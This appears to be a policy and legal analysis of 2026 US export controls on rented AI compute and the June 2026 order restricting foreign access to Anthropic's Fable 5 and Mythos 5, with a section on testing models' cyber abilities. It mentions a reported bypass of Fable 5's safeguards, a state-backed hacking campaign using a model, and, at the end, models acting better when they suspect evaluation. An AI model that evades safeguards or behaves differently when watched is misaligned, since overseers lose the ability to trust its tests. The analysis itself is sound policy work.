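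It is less clear whether an operator needs a licence when two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not settle whether operators must add together the chips rented by separate customers. If they don't have to, an operator could rent 700 H100s in one data centre to each of ten Chinese companies without needing a licence under section 744.24.

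#### An older control with a 50 per cent test

Even a rental below 12 million TPP can need a licence. Since October 2023, exporters have needed one to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now interprets "for an entity" to include such a company renting more than half of a data centre's computing power.

A data centre with 1,300 H100s might rent 700 of them to a Chinese company. Those chips total 11.1 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but they make up 54 per cent of the data centre's chips, so the older control applies. If the data centre had 1,500 H100s, the same rental would make up 47 per cent and neither control would apply. An operator could therefore avoid the older control by adding chips, without renting fewer to the Chinese company.

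BIS maintains that the 2023 wording always had this meaning, and Holland & Knight report that it wants companies to disclose violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster call its claims about past deals contestable. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. WilmerHale question whether the law clearly gives BIS authority over all of this.

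#### Intermediaries and presumed knowledge

The control also applies when a restricted company gets the computing power through someone else. In the introduction to the rule, BIS interprets it as covering a data centre whose customer trains, or helps train, a model for a restricted company, or provides models to such a company.

Providing models is a broad category. Suppose Quillmere runs its own model on servers in Malaysia and sells access to a Chinese airline. Quillmere then becomes an intermediary, and the computing power it uses for the airline may count towards the 12 million. The rule would not cover the same sale if the servers were in Oregon.

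A chip supplier usually does not know who a data centre's customers are. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. The supplier must ask the data centre how it screens its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes under the new rule that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before it ships.

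Without this presumption, suppliers would have a good reason not to ask. But the presumption could penalise a data centre that has no Chinese customers and has promised its customers confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

#### Changes after delivery

A data centre operator can import chips lawfully and still need a licence later. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local companies, and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese games company. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the operator needs a licence for it. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that a supplier shipping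 without a licence must in certain cases warn the buyer of this requirement.

Buying servers built outside the United States does not avoid the licence requirements. The rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American parts, but BIS has removed that exemption where someone knows the chips will go to a use prohibited under section 744.24.

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that an operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied. An operator without one would "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. It also does not specify what happens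 to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer.

### Countries where the shipment itself needs a licence

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS thinks the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), this kind of requirement already applied to about 40 countries.

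Another National Law Review (2026) article on the rule says BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS has warned that it may take measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the chips, the quantities and the parties involved. Quillmere could therefore receive 10,000 H100s at its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian company buying them for itself would need one. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so Quillmere would need a licence to rent 758 of the chips, less than 8 per cent, to a Chinese company.

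In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates became the first Arab country in Country Group A:5, a list of trusted partners (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, wrote that this prepared the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips without a licence. Law firms describe the November rule's effect on the UAE differently. Holland & Knight say that it imposes a new licence requirement, while *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* says that it preserves the favourable treatment from July.

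The rule's own summary names only the other five countries. The two accounts also agree on most of what an exporter must do. An exporter needs no licence if BIS has already approved every company in the transaction, and generally needs one otherwise. *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* adds that BIS will presume approval when it reviews these applications, which is better treatment than Malaysia gets. The accounts disagree mainly about whether to call this a new burden. Approved companies in the UAE must still comply with the 12 million TPP control.

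A Chinese company could also design its own chips and hire a foreign factory to make them. BIS presumes that chips made with the most advanced processes are controlled data-centre chips unless the factory can show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways of rebutting that presumption when the designer or its parent is in China, one of the five newly listed countries or certain others. The rule also affects friendly countries such as Israel. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has individually approved them.

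### What 12 million TPP can do

At full speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation they perform 3.0 × 10^17 a second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days, and would need about ten and a half years to reach 10^26. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would cut this to a little over five years, which is still far too slow for a developer competing at the frontier.

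If BIS wanted only to prevent frontier training, it could have set a much higher threshold. Training a model with 10^26 operations in one year takes about 8,000 H100s, which total 127 million TPP, at the same utilisation and 16-bit precision. A threshold of 100 million TPP would have covered a customer training at that scale without covering many smaller ones.

The lower number makes more sense as a limit on smaller training runs. In 90 days, 758 H100s could train a model with 30 billion active parameters on about 13 trillion tokens. They could complete the final training of the distilled copy of Quillmere's model, described earlier, in about 70 days. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, in two years the same 758 chips could take three and a half months to train a model that matches one requiring 10^26 operations today.

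They could also run a powerful model for many users. Quillmere's model has 400 billion active parameters and needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to produce each token. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text. At an assumed 10 per cent utilisation, the 758 H100s would produce about 94,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 1,900 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 had about thirty targets, and this hardware could run about sixty copies of the model against each one.

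The Bureau of Industry and Security gives both purposes in the rule, which refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold fits both better than it fits frontier training. But a company can split up running a model much more easily than training it. Chips that train a single model together must keep exchanging updates, so spreading the work over several sites would probably make them "linked". Copies of a finished model can answer requests independently, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and each operator might correctly conclude that it was below the threshold.

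The threshold also does not depend on how long the chips are used. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds 12 million TPP but, at 40 per cent utilisation, performs only about 3.4 × 10^23 operations. Another company could rent 750 H100s for a year, stay below the threshold and perform twenty-seven times as many. A limit on total operations would suit these two cases better, but the operator would have to record how much computing each customer used, and a supplier could not know the total when it shipped the chips.

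### Three customers

The rule's treatment of three invented customers depends on who they are, how they get the computing power and what they do with it.

The Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen robotics company wants to rent H100s in a Norwegian data centre that has 5,000 of them. The subsidiary counts as a restricted company because of its parent. The data centre's operator needs no licence if the subsidiary rents 500 chips (7.9 million TPP) and no other restricted company uses the data centre, but it does need one if the subsidiary rents 1,000.

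The parent might then move its headquarters to Singapore, or sell the subsidiary to a new holding company there. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule by restructuring, so customer checks must cover control as well as ownership. Holland & Knight think this widens the meaning of "ultimate parent". A founder in Shenzhen who kept most of the voting rights might well bring the company back within the rule. A Chinese investment fund with a 5 per cent stake and no influence probably would not, but the supplier would still have to find out about it.

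**A non-Chinese firm with a Chinese client.** A Dutch company rents 1,000 H100s in the same data centre to train a model for a bank in Beijing. The bank has no contract with the data centre and never logs in. BIS's explanation directly covers this arrangement because the Dutch company is training a model for a restricted company. A licence is required if the supplier or operator knows about the bank, and if the Dutch company refuses to discuss its clients, that could count as knowledge.

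The result changes if the Dutch company trains the model for its own business and the bank buys a copy a year later. The company wasn't training it for the bank, and transferring the file takes almost no computing power. ECCN 4E091, which controlled exports of model weights, no longer exists. The bank could therefore find it easier to buy a finished model than to commission an identical one.

A Chinese online retailer that rents 2,000 H100s, or 31.7 million TPP, to decide which products to show its customers would be well above the threshold. However, the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content. The exemption requires a report to BIS, and the system must perform only those functions. BIS considers that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The same chips could train a language model just as well, so the exemption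 depends on the retailer using them as it said it would.

Suppose the retailer adds a shopping assistant that writes answers to customers' questions, and runs it on another 300 H100s in the same data centre. The assistant uses only 4.7 million TPP by itself, but it does not qualify for the exemption because it generates new content. Holland & Knight describe the exemption as covering computing power used exclusively for recommendations, which suggests that the original 2,000 chips would remain exempt. WilmerHale describe it as applying when the data centre provides computing power *only* for a recommender. Read strictly, that could leave all 2,300 chips without an exemption.

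A recommender that uses a language model internally is harder still to classify. It might read product reviews and use them to rank the products, without showing the customer any generated text. WilmerHale say that the exemption excludes systems designed or used to generate new content, so this recommender might qualify for it. *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* says that the exemption excludes any system incorporating a generative model, which would rule this recommender out.

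## Whether foreign use of a hosted model is an export

The November 2026 rule on rented computing works by licensing chips, which have to be shipped. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before foreigners could use two AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even though nothing would be shipped. The department dropped the requirement eighteen days later. The order assumed that a company exports something when a foreigner sends a question to its servers and gets a reply, which US export law had never clearly established.

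### The June 2026 order

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was the public version, and its filters blocked requests that might help an attacker and passed them to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos in early June.

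Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and it took effect immediately. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the requirement covered sending the models anywhere outside the United States and also applied to every foreign person inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

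The order allowed Americans in the United States to keep using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms, which let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, so the model with weaker safeguards came back first. This makes some sense if the government was worried about unknown users, because it had approved the Mythos users by name and could not do that for the public. But a foreign researcher at Anthropic could now work on Mythos 5 without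 a licence and still needed one for Fable 5, the more heavily protected version of the same model.

Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days.

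### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides trace the order to a report of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic attributes the report to researchers at Amazon. The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, claiming that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. That reason would apply to any model with the same abilities, even if no one had found a way around its safeguards.

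Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and says it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the most serious result in the report.

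If those tests are right, the reported bypass gave foreigners almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what the report demonstrated. A narrow bypass can be an early sign of a broader one, and Anthropic had said publicly that someone would probably find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government's case is harder to assess because it rests on statements from officials and Sacks rather than published tests.

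During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The government did get a fix, but this doesn't show that the original problem was serious, because a company whose main product is offline has a strong reason to fix even a small problem.

### What counts as an export

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control goods, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the design of a radar component. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* contains the relevant definitions.

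Sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, whoever receives it. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. This rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

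A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives technology or source code in speech or writing. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are not foreign persons.

Not every export needs a licence, so the government had to establish both that foreign use of the models was an export and that it could require a licence for that use. Lutnick's letter could at most establish the second point.

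In June 2026 the thing exported could have been the models' weights, particular answers, or access to the models.

### The weights

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law. If Quillmere copies its weights to a data centre in Malaysia, it sends an item out of the country, which is an export even if only its American staff ever access the servers. An exclusion for strongly encrypted files might cover a backup copy, but probably not a working model, because the servers have to decrypt the weights to run it.

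A person who uses Fable 5 through a website never receives the weights, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary customers. It would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights directly, and Rozenshtein points out that they might include the researchers who could repair the safeguards.

Even for employees, the result depends on how the law classifies weights. Showing them to a French researcher in San Francisco is a deemed export to France if they are technology, but not if they are object code. Weights resemble object code in one respect, since nobody can usefully read them and only a computer can use them.

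BIS classified model weights as "technology" in its 2025 control, ECCN 4E091 (the E marks the control list's technology group). The letter to Anthropic relied on other provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most detailed critique of the order, also concludes that giving employees the weights is probably a release of technology.

### The answers

A model's answer does leave the United States when the user is abroad, and it reaches the user in writing. If it contains controlled technology, both definitions fit well. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law covers such information whether a person or a machine produced it. An engineer who emails a controlled radar design to a foreign company has exported it, and the company gains just as much if it gets the design from a chatbot.

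There is some evidence that this can happen. The Law Reform Institute, the group behind the article, put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers. An expert in ITAR, the State Department's separate export rules for weapons, helped judge the answers. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weaponry. Nobody tested the answers by building anything, so the results show that models can produce the kind of information that is controlled, but not that the information works.

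An AI company might reply that it trained its models on public text, and that published information is outside the EAR. This is a good defence for most answers, but it fails when a model combines scattered facts into something nobody has published, since a private reply to one customer is not itself a publication. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Fable 5 might be exempt because so many people could use it. This is one of the essay's weaker points, since the exemption covers material that people can freely pass on, and no customer could pass on the model.

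It is less obvious who the exporter would be. Just Security argues that it is the company, because the company decides who may use the model and which requests to block. The company could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model, since those penalties do not require fault. But in 2009 BIS advised that a cloud computing company does not export the data customers produce on its computers, because the customer gets the main benefit. It added that a foreign customer cannot be the exporter either, because an exporter has to be in the United States. By this reasoning, no one would be the exporter when a chatbot gives a foreign user controlled information. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an AI company supplies the information as well as the computer.

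The government's strongest argument starts from these answers. Rozenshtein notes that the control list includes equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer needed to develop or use those items could count as technology. An answer might also be a working attack program, which is software, and sending software abroad is an export.

This argument covers only some answers. When Fable 5 translates a letter for a customer in Lisbon, the reply contains nothing that the EAR control. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that the filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is what it and Anthropic disagreed about.

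The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter named the two models but no particular answers, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that it did not identify the controlled items for which the models were supposed to be necessary. Without that information, Anthropic could not have designed a filter to comply. But Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading, in which the government was worried about the models' ability to help attackers and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

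### Access

If access to a hosted model is itself an export, the order makes sense as written, because every foreign user has access. But BIS's earlier advice strongly suggests that access alone is not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) first addressed whether foreign use of hosted computing is an export when a company asked about renting out computing power over the internet. BIS replied that the company would be providing a service, not sending the customer goods, software or technology, so a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. It made an exception for a provider that knows its service will directly help someone develop missiles or chemical or biological weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing US Export Controls* (2013) noted that BIS was then the only major US export agency that had issued formal guidance on the cloud.

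In January 2011 BIS advised that a cloud company whose foreign network administrators might see controlled files stored by its customers was making no deemed export, because the company was not an exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) replied that the purpose of the deemed-export rule is to cover people who are not exporters in the usual sense. This criticism is fair, and it makes the 2011 opinion the least useful of the three for Anthropic. The opinion also concerned customers' files, while a chatbot's answers come from the provider's own product.

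The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the service most similar to a hosted model. The company that requested it let customers use programs on its servers without downloading them. Some programs contained encryption that the company could not have sent to certain foreign governments without a licence. BIS advised that those governments could use the programs on an American server without a licence because no software left the country. It gave the same answer for a server abroad if the company had lawfully exported the software there.

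If a foreign government can use controlled software this way without receiving an export, then presumably so can a foreign member of the public who uses Fable 5. However, BIS cautioned that "there may be export of technology in this context". In its example, the user sends in data and gets the same data back in processed form, but a person who asks a chatbot how something works may get back information they did not have before. BIS's caution therefore supports controlling particular answers, but not treating access alone as an export.

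The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) states that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A customer who could ask Fable 5 a dangerous question, but has not, has only potential access. The Bureau also wrote that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from narrow exceptions for weapons work and for servicing items involved in a violation.

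The government could answer that access lets people copy a model through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes, with a lot of effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. By that reasoning, the possibility of reconstruction should not matter for chatbots either. The comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it is a poor reason to cut off someone who asks ten a day.

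A December 2024 rule may be more useful to the government. Under it, a "software key" that lets a customer use a program needs the same licence as the program. An account on a hosted model similarly lets a customer use the model. But the rule appears to cover customers who already have the software and need a key to run it, and BIS advised in 2014 that cloud customers don't receive the software.

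The three cloud opinions are letters to particular companies about particular facts. They do not bind BIS as a regulation would, and BIS can change its position. But Mayer Brown reports that the industry has relied on them widely and that they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued over the order.

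### The two legal grounds in the letter

Mayer Brown identifies two provisions that the letter relied on. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on "emerging" technologies that are essential to national security. Because the section concerns the technology and not the user, it could support a worldwide restriction. But the section covers the export, reexport and transfer of technology, so it does not help the government show that using a model is an export.

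The same section sets out a process for deciding what counts as an emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public before it acted against the two models. They understood the section to require both steps.

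The letter also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this section lets it require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service or help its work. The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers a few heavily sanctioned states such as Iran and North Korea.

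The concern about military intelligence was reasonable. Anthropic had already attributed a hacking campaign that used its service to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk. But section 744.22(b) concerns intelligence services in roughly ten countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country, including Britain, Canada and Japan.

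A ban based on nationality assumes that the company can check its users' nationality, and Anthropic couldn't. This weakens the best defence of the ban's breadth, the "diversion risks" mentioned in Lutnick's second letter. The defence is that a Russian intelligence officer might use an account in the name of a Portuguese student, so only a ban on everyone abroad would keep the officer out. But the officer could as easily pose as an American student.

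BIS normally uses is-informed letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes earlier letters that required licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Those sellers knew which transactions to stop.

A ban on providing services would have suited a hosted model better. The Export Control Reform Act covers some activities of Americans even when they export nothing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the related regulations to cover assistance to foreign military intelligence services. Under that approach, the government could have told Anthropic not to serve such users without having to call a chat session an export, but it would have had no basis for cutting off a bank in London.

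BIS could instead have published a temporary entry on the control list for models with certain abilities, which Mayer Brown suggests for the future. Other developers would then know whether their models were covered. Such an entry would not settle whether access to a listed model is an export.

### Three users

Under BIS's advice from 2009 to 2016, none of the three users below receives an export just by using a hosted model. The result is different if they receive the weights or an answer containing controlled technology, and different again under the June order.

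| User | Weights or a controlled answer | Licence needed under the June order? |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa | Deemed export to Canada, if the material is technology or source code | Yes |
| British bank in London | Export to the United Kingdom | Yes |
| US citizen in Beijing | Export to China | Yes in Axios's account, no in Anthropic's |

A Canadian engineer in the United States uses Fable 5 to check code. Nothing crosses a border, so the government would need the deemed-export rule to treat this use as an export. An ordinary answer about a bug reveals no controlled technology. Even if one did, the export would be to Canada. Exports to Canada often need no licence, and Canada is not on the military-intelligence list.

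A colleague, also Canadian, has a green card. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* confirms that the rule does not apply to permanent residents, so this colleague could have used Fable 5 throughout June if Anthropic had been able to tell the two Canadians apart. The rule uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian.

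The British bank sends questions from London to a server in Oregon. Because the bank is outside the United States, the deemed-export rule for people inside the country does not apply, and only the answers could leave the country. If the bank asks for a summary of a mortgage contract, the answer isn't controlled. If it asks for help testing its own network and receives a working attack program, the program is software sent abroad, and whether it needs a licence depends on the control list.

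The bank's New York office would have needed a licence under the order if it were a branch of the British company, because the regulations treat a company incorporated outside the United States as a foreign person. A subsidiary incorporated in Delaware would not have needed one, but its British employees on work visas would still have been foreign persons. The subsidiary could have kept its account but would have had to stop those employees from using it.

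Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, which would have let the US citizen in Beijing keep using both models. Axios, however, reported that the order also covered any location outside the United States, and the Harvard Law Review essay quotes wording from the letter about "sending or taking" the model abroad. That wording follows the ordinary definition of an export, which depends on where an item goes, not on the recipient's nationality. A controlled chip design sent to an American in Beijing is an export to China. If the American works for a Chinese military contractor, the risk of diversion is far greater than with the engineer in Seattle, but a check of nationality alone would have blocked the engineer and let the American in.

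## Assessing how dangerous a model is before foreigners can use it

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 order named two models because officials thought they were unusually dangerous, regardless of how much compute Anthropic had used to train them. A government that wants to restrict models based on how dangerous they are has to measure the danger, preferably before foreigners get access. Testers usually pick a harm, such as a break-in at a company, and give the model tasks that resemble it. If the model scores above a chosen level, the government may require a licence, ask for a delay or demand better safeguards.

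### Ability, safeguards and marginal risk

Testers measure a model's ability by switching off its safeguards and seeing what it can do. The result approximates the most that any user could get from it. Safeguard strength is how hard it is for a user to get that much, which depends on how often the filters block dangerous requests and how much skill it takes to evade them. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond the harm people could already do with other available models and tools, including search engines and ordinary hacking software.

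Suppose that Quillmere's model, with its safeguards off, completes a simulated break-in in 70 per cent of attempts, and that the best downloadable model manages 10 per cent. Quillmere hosts its model, and 5 per cent of would-be attackers can get past the safeguards. The rest use the downloadable model instead. The average attacker's success rate is then:

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 10% = 13%

Without Quillmere's model, the risk would have been 10 per cent, so the marginal risk is 3 percentage points. In the table, the circumstances change but the test result stays at 70 per cent.

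| Quillmere's release | Average attacker's success rate | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, and 5 per cent of attackers get past the safeguards | 13% | 3 points |
| Hosted, and someone has published a bypass that anyone can copy | 70% | 60 points |
| Open-weight | 70% | 60 points |
| Hosted or open-weight, but a rival has already published an equally able model | 70% | None |

An official who looks only at ability would treat all four cases alike and probably block the release, while one who looks at marginal risk would allow the first and last and worry about the other two. The first case can also suddenly become the second without anyone altering the model.

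These numbers are invented, and no government has good estimates of the real ones. The 5 per cent is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on who the attackers are and how long they keep trying. Success rates also leave out the number of attacks, which may rise if an easier tool attracts people who would never have tried the harder one.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline. If the baseline is whatever is available on the day of release, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises attackers' success rate by less than 10 percentage points, and each new model raises it by 5 points over the one before. After ten releases, the rate has risen by 50 points, and the regulator has approved every model. The regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline at one date, but then it would eventually restrict models that add nothing to what anyone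 can already download.

"Available" also needs a definition. A model that only approved American companies can use is not available to a foreign attacker. A model hosted by a company that closes suspicious accounts is less available than a downloaded copy.

### The same bypass, measured two ways

In the dispute over Fable 5, the government emphasised the model's ability and the bypass of its safeguards. Anthropic emphasised marginal risk, pointing to other public models that could match what the bypass had produced. Both could be right, because a safeguard can fail even if the first output it lets through is harmless.

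Marginal risk depends on the most that the bypass would have let an attacker do, which Anthropic's comparison did not measure. A better test would have run Fable 5, with the bypass, on tasks that downloadable models fail. If Fable 5 had succeeded, the marginal risk would have been large, even if the original demonstration was trivial. If the filters had still blocked those tasks, a worldwide shutdown would have been hard to justify. Neither side has published such a test.

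One official's other reason was that the government needed time to strengthen its own security. This reason was based only on the model's ability. It supports a delay rather than a permanent ban, because the danger falls as defenders fix the flaws the model can find.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives the results of two tests.

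ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 tasks. Each starts from a recent flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The benchmark records how far the model gets, from reproducing a crash, through reading and writing memory that should be out of reach, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

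Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in June, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

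| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

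Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. For one completion in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. For seven in ten, it runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. The average number of steps is better evidence of a gap because it also uses information from the failed attempts. According to Digital Today, the older OpenAI model GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation twice in ten attempts. That is not meaningfully different from Kimi K3's one completion.

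Even a low success rate may be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. With a stronger model that raises the chance to 70 per cent per attempt, two attempts are enough. Saving about twenty attempts matters a lot if each one is expensive or likely to alert the victim, and much less otherwise.

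This simulation had no active defenders, and the testers did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. They had also built in a route for the attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report the British government's view that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A model that completes The Last Ones could therefore fail against a company with a competent security team.

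The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI also place models on a combined scale of cyber ability, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, for example raising an even chance to about 91 per cent. Kimi K3's position on this scale is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is much less certain than the positions of models given many tests.

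The most important caveat for policy is that the testers disabled the closed American models' system-level safeguards but tested Kimi K3 with its own safeguards in place. The assessment therefore shows that the American models are more capable, but a foreign attacker with an ordinary account might still get more help from Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 added some marginal risk over GLM-5.2, averaging six more steps and scoring eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. An American official could do little with that information, because the assessment came out on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to publish the weights. TechInformed reports that the company later published them under a custom licence. The result is more useful as a baseline, since a hosted American model that is no better than Kimi K3 at cyberattacks adds little to what foreigners can already download.

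This baseline is rising. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models shrank in 2026. If that continues, restricting a closed model will reduce marginal risk for less and less time.

### What the tests can miss

A model that passes a test can do the task under the test's conditions, but a model that fails may also be capable of it, because the testers may have written poor instructions or stopped too soon. The 100-million-token limit, for example, disadvantages models that need many tokens to make progress, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more. Governments should therefore treat most scores as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, particularly for new models whose behaviour the testers do not yet know.

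Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it would for a real user. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of one model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance whether it follows its instructions when it could get away with breaking them.

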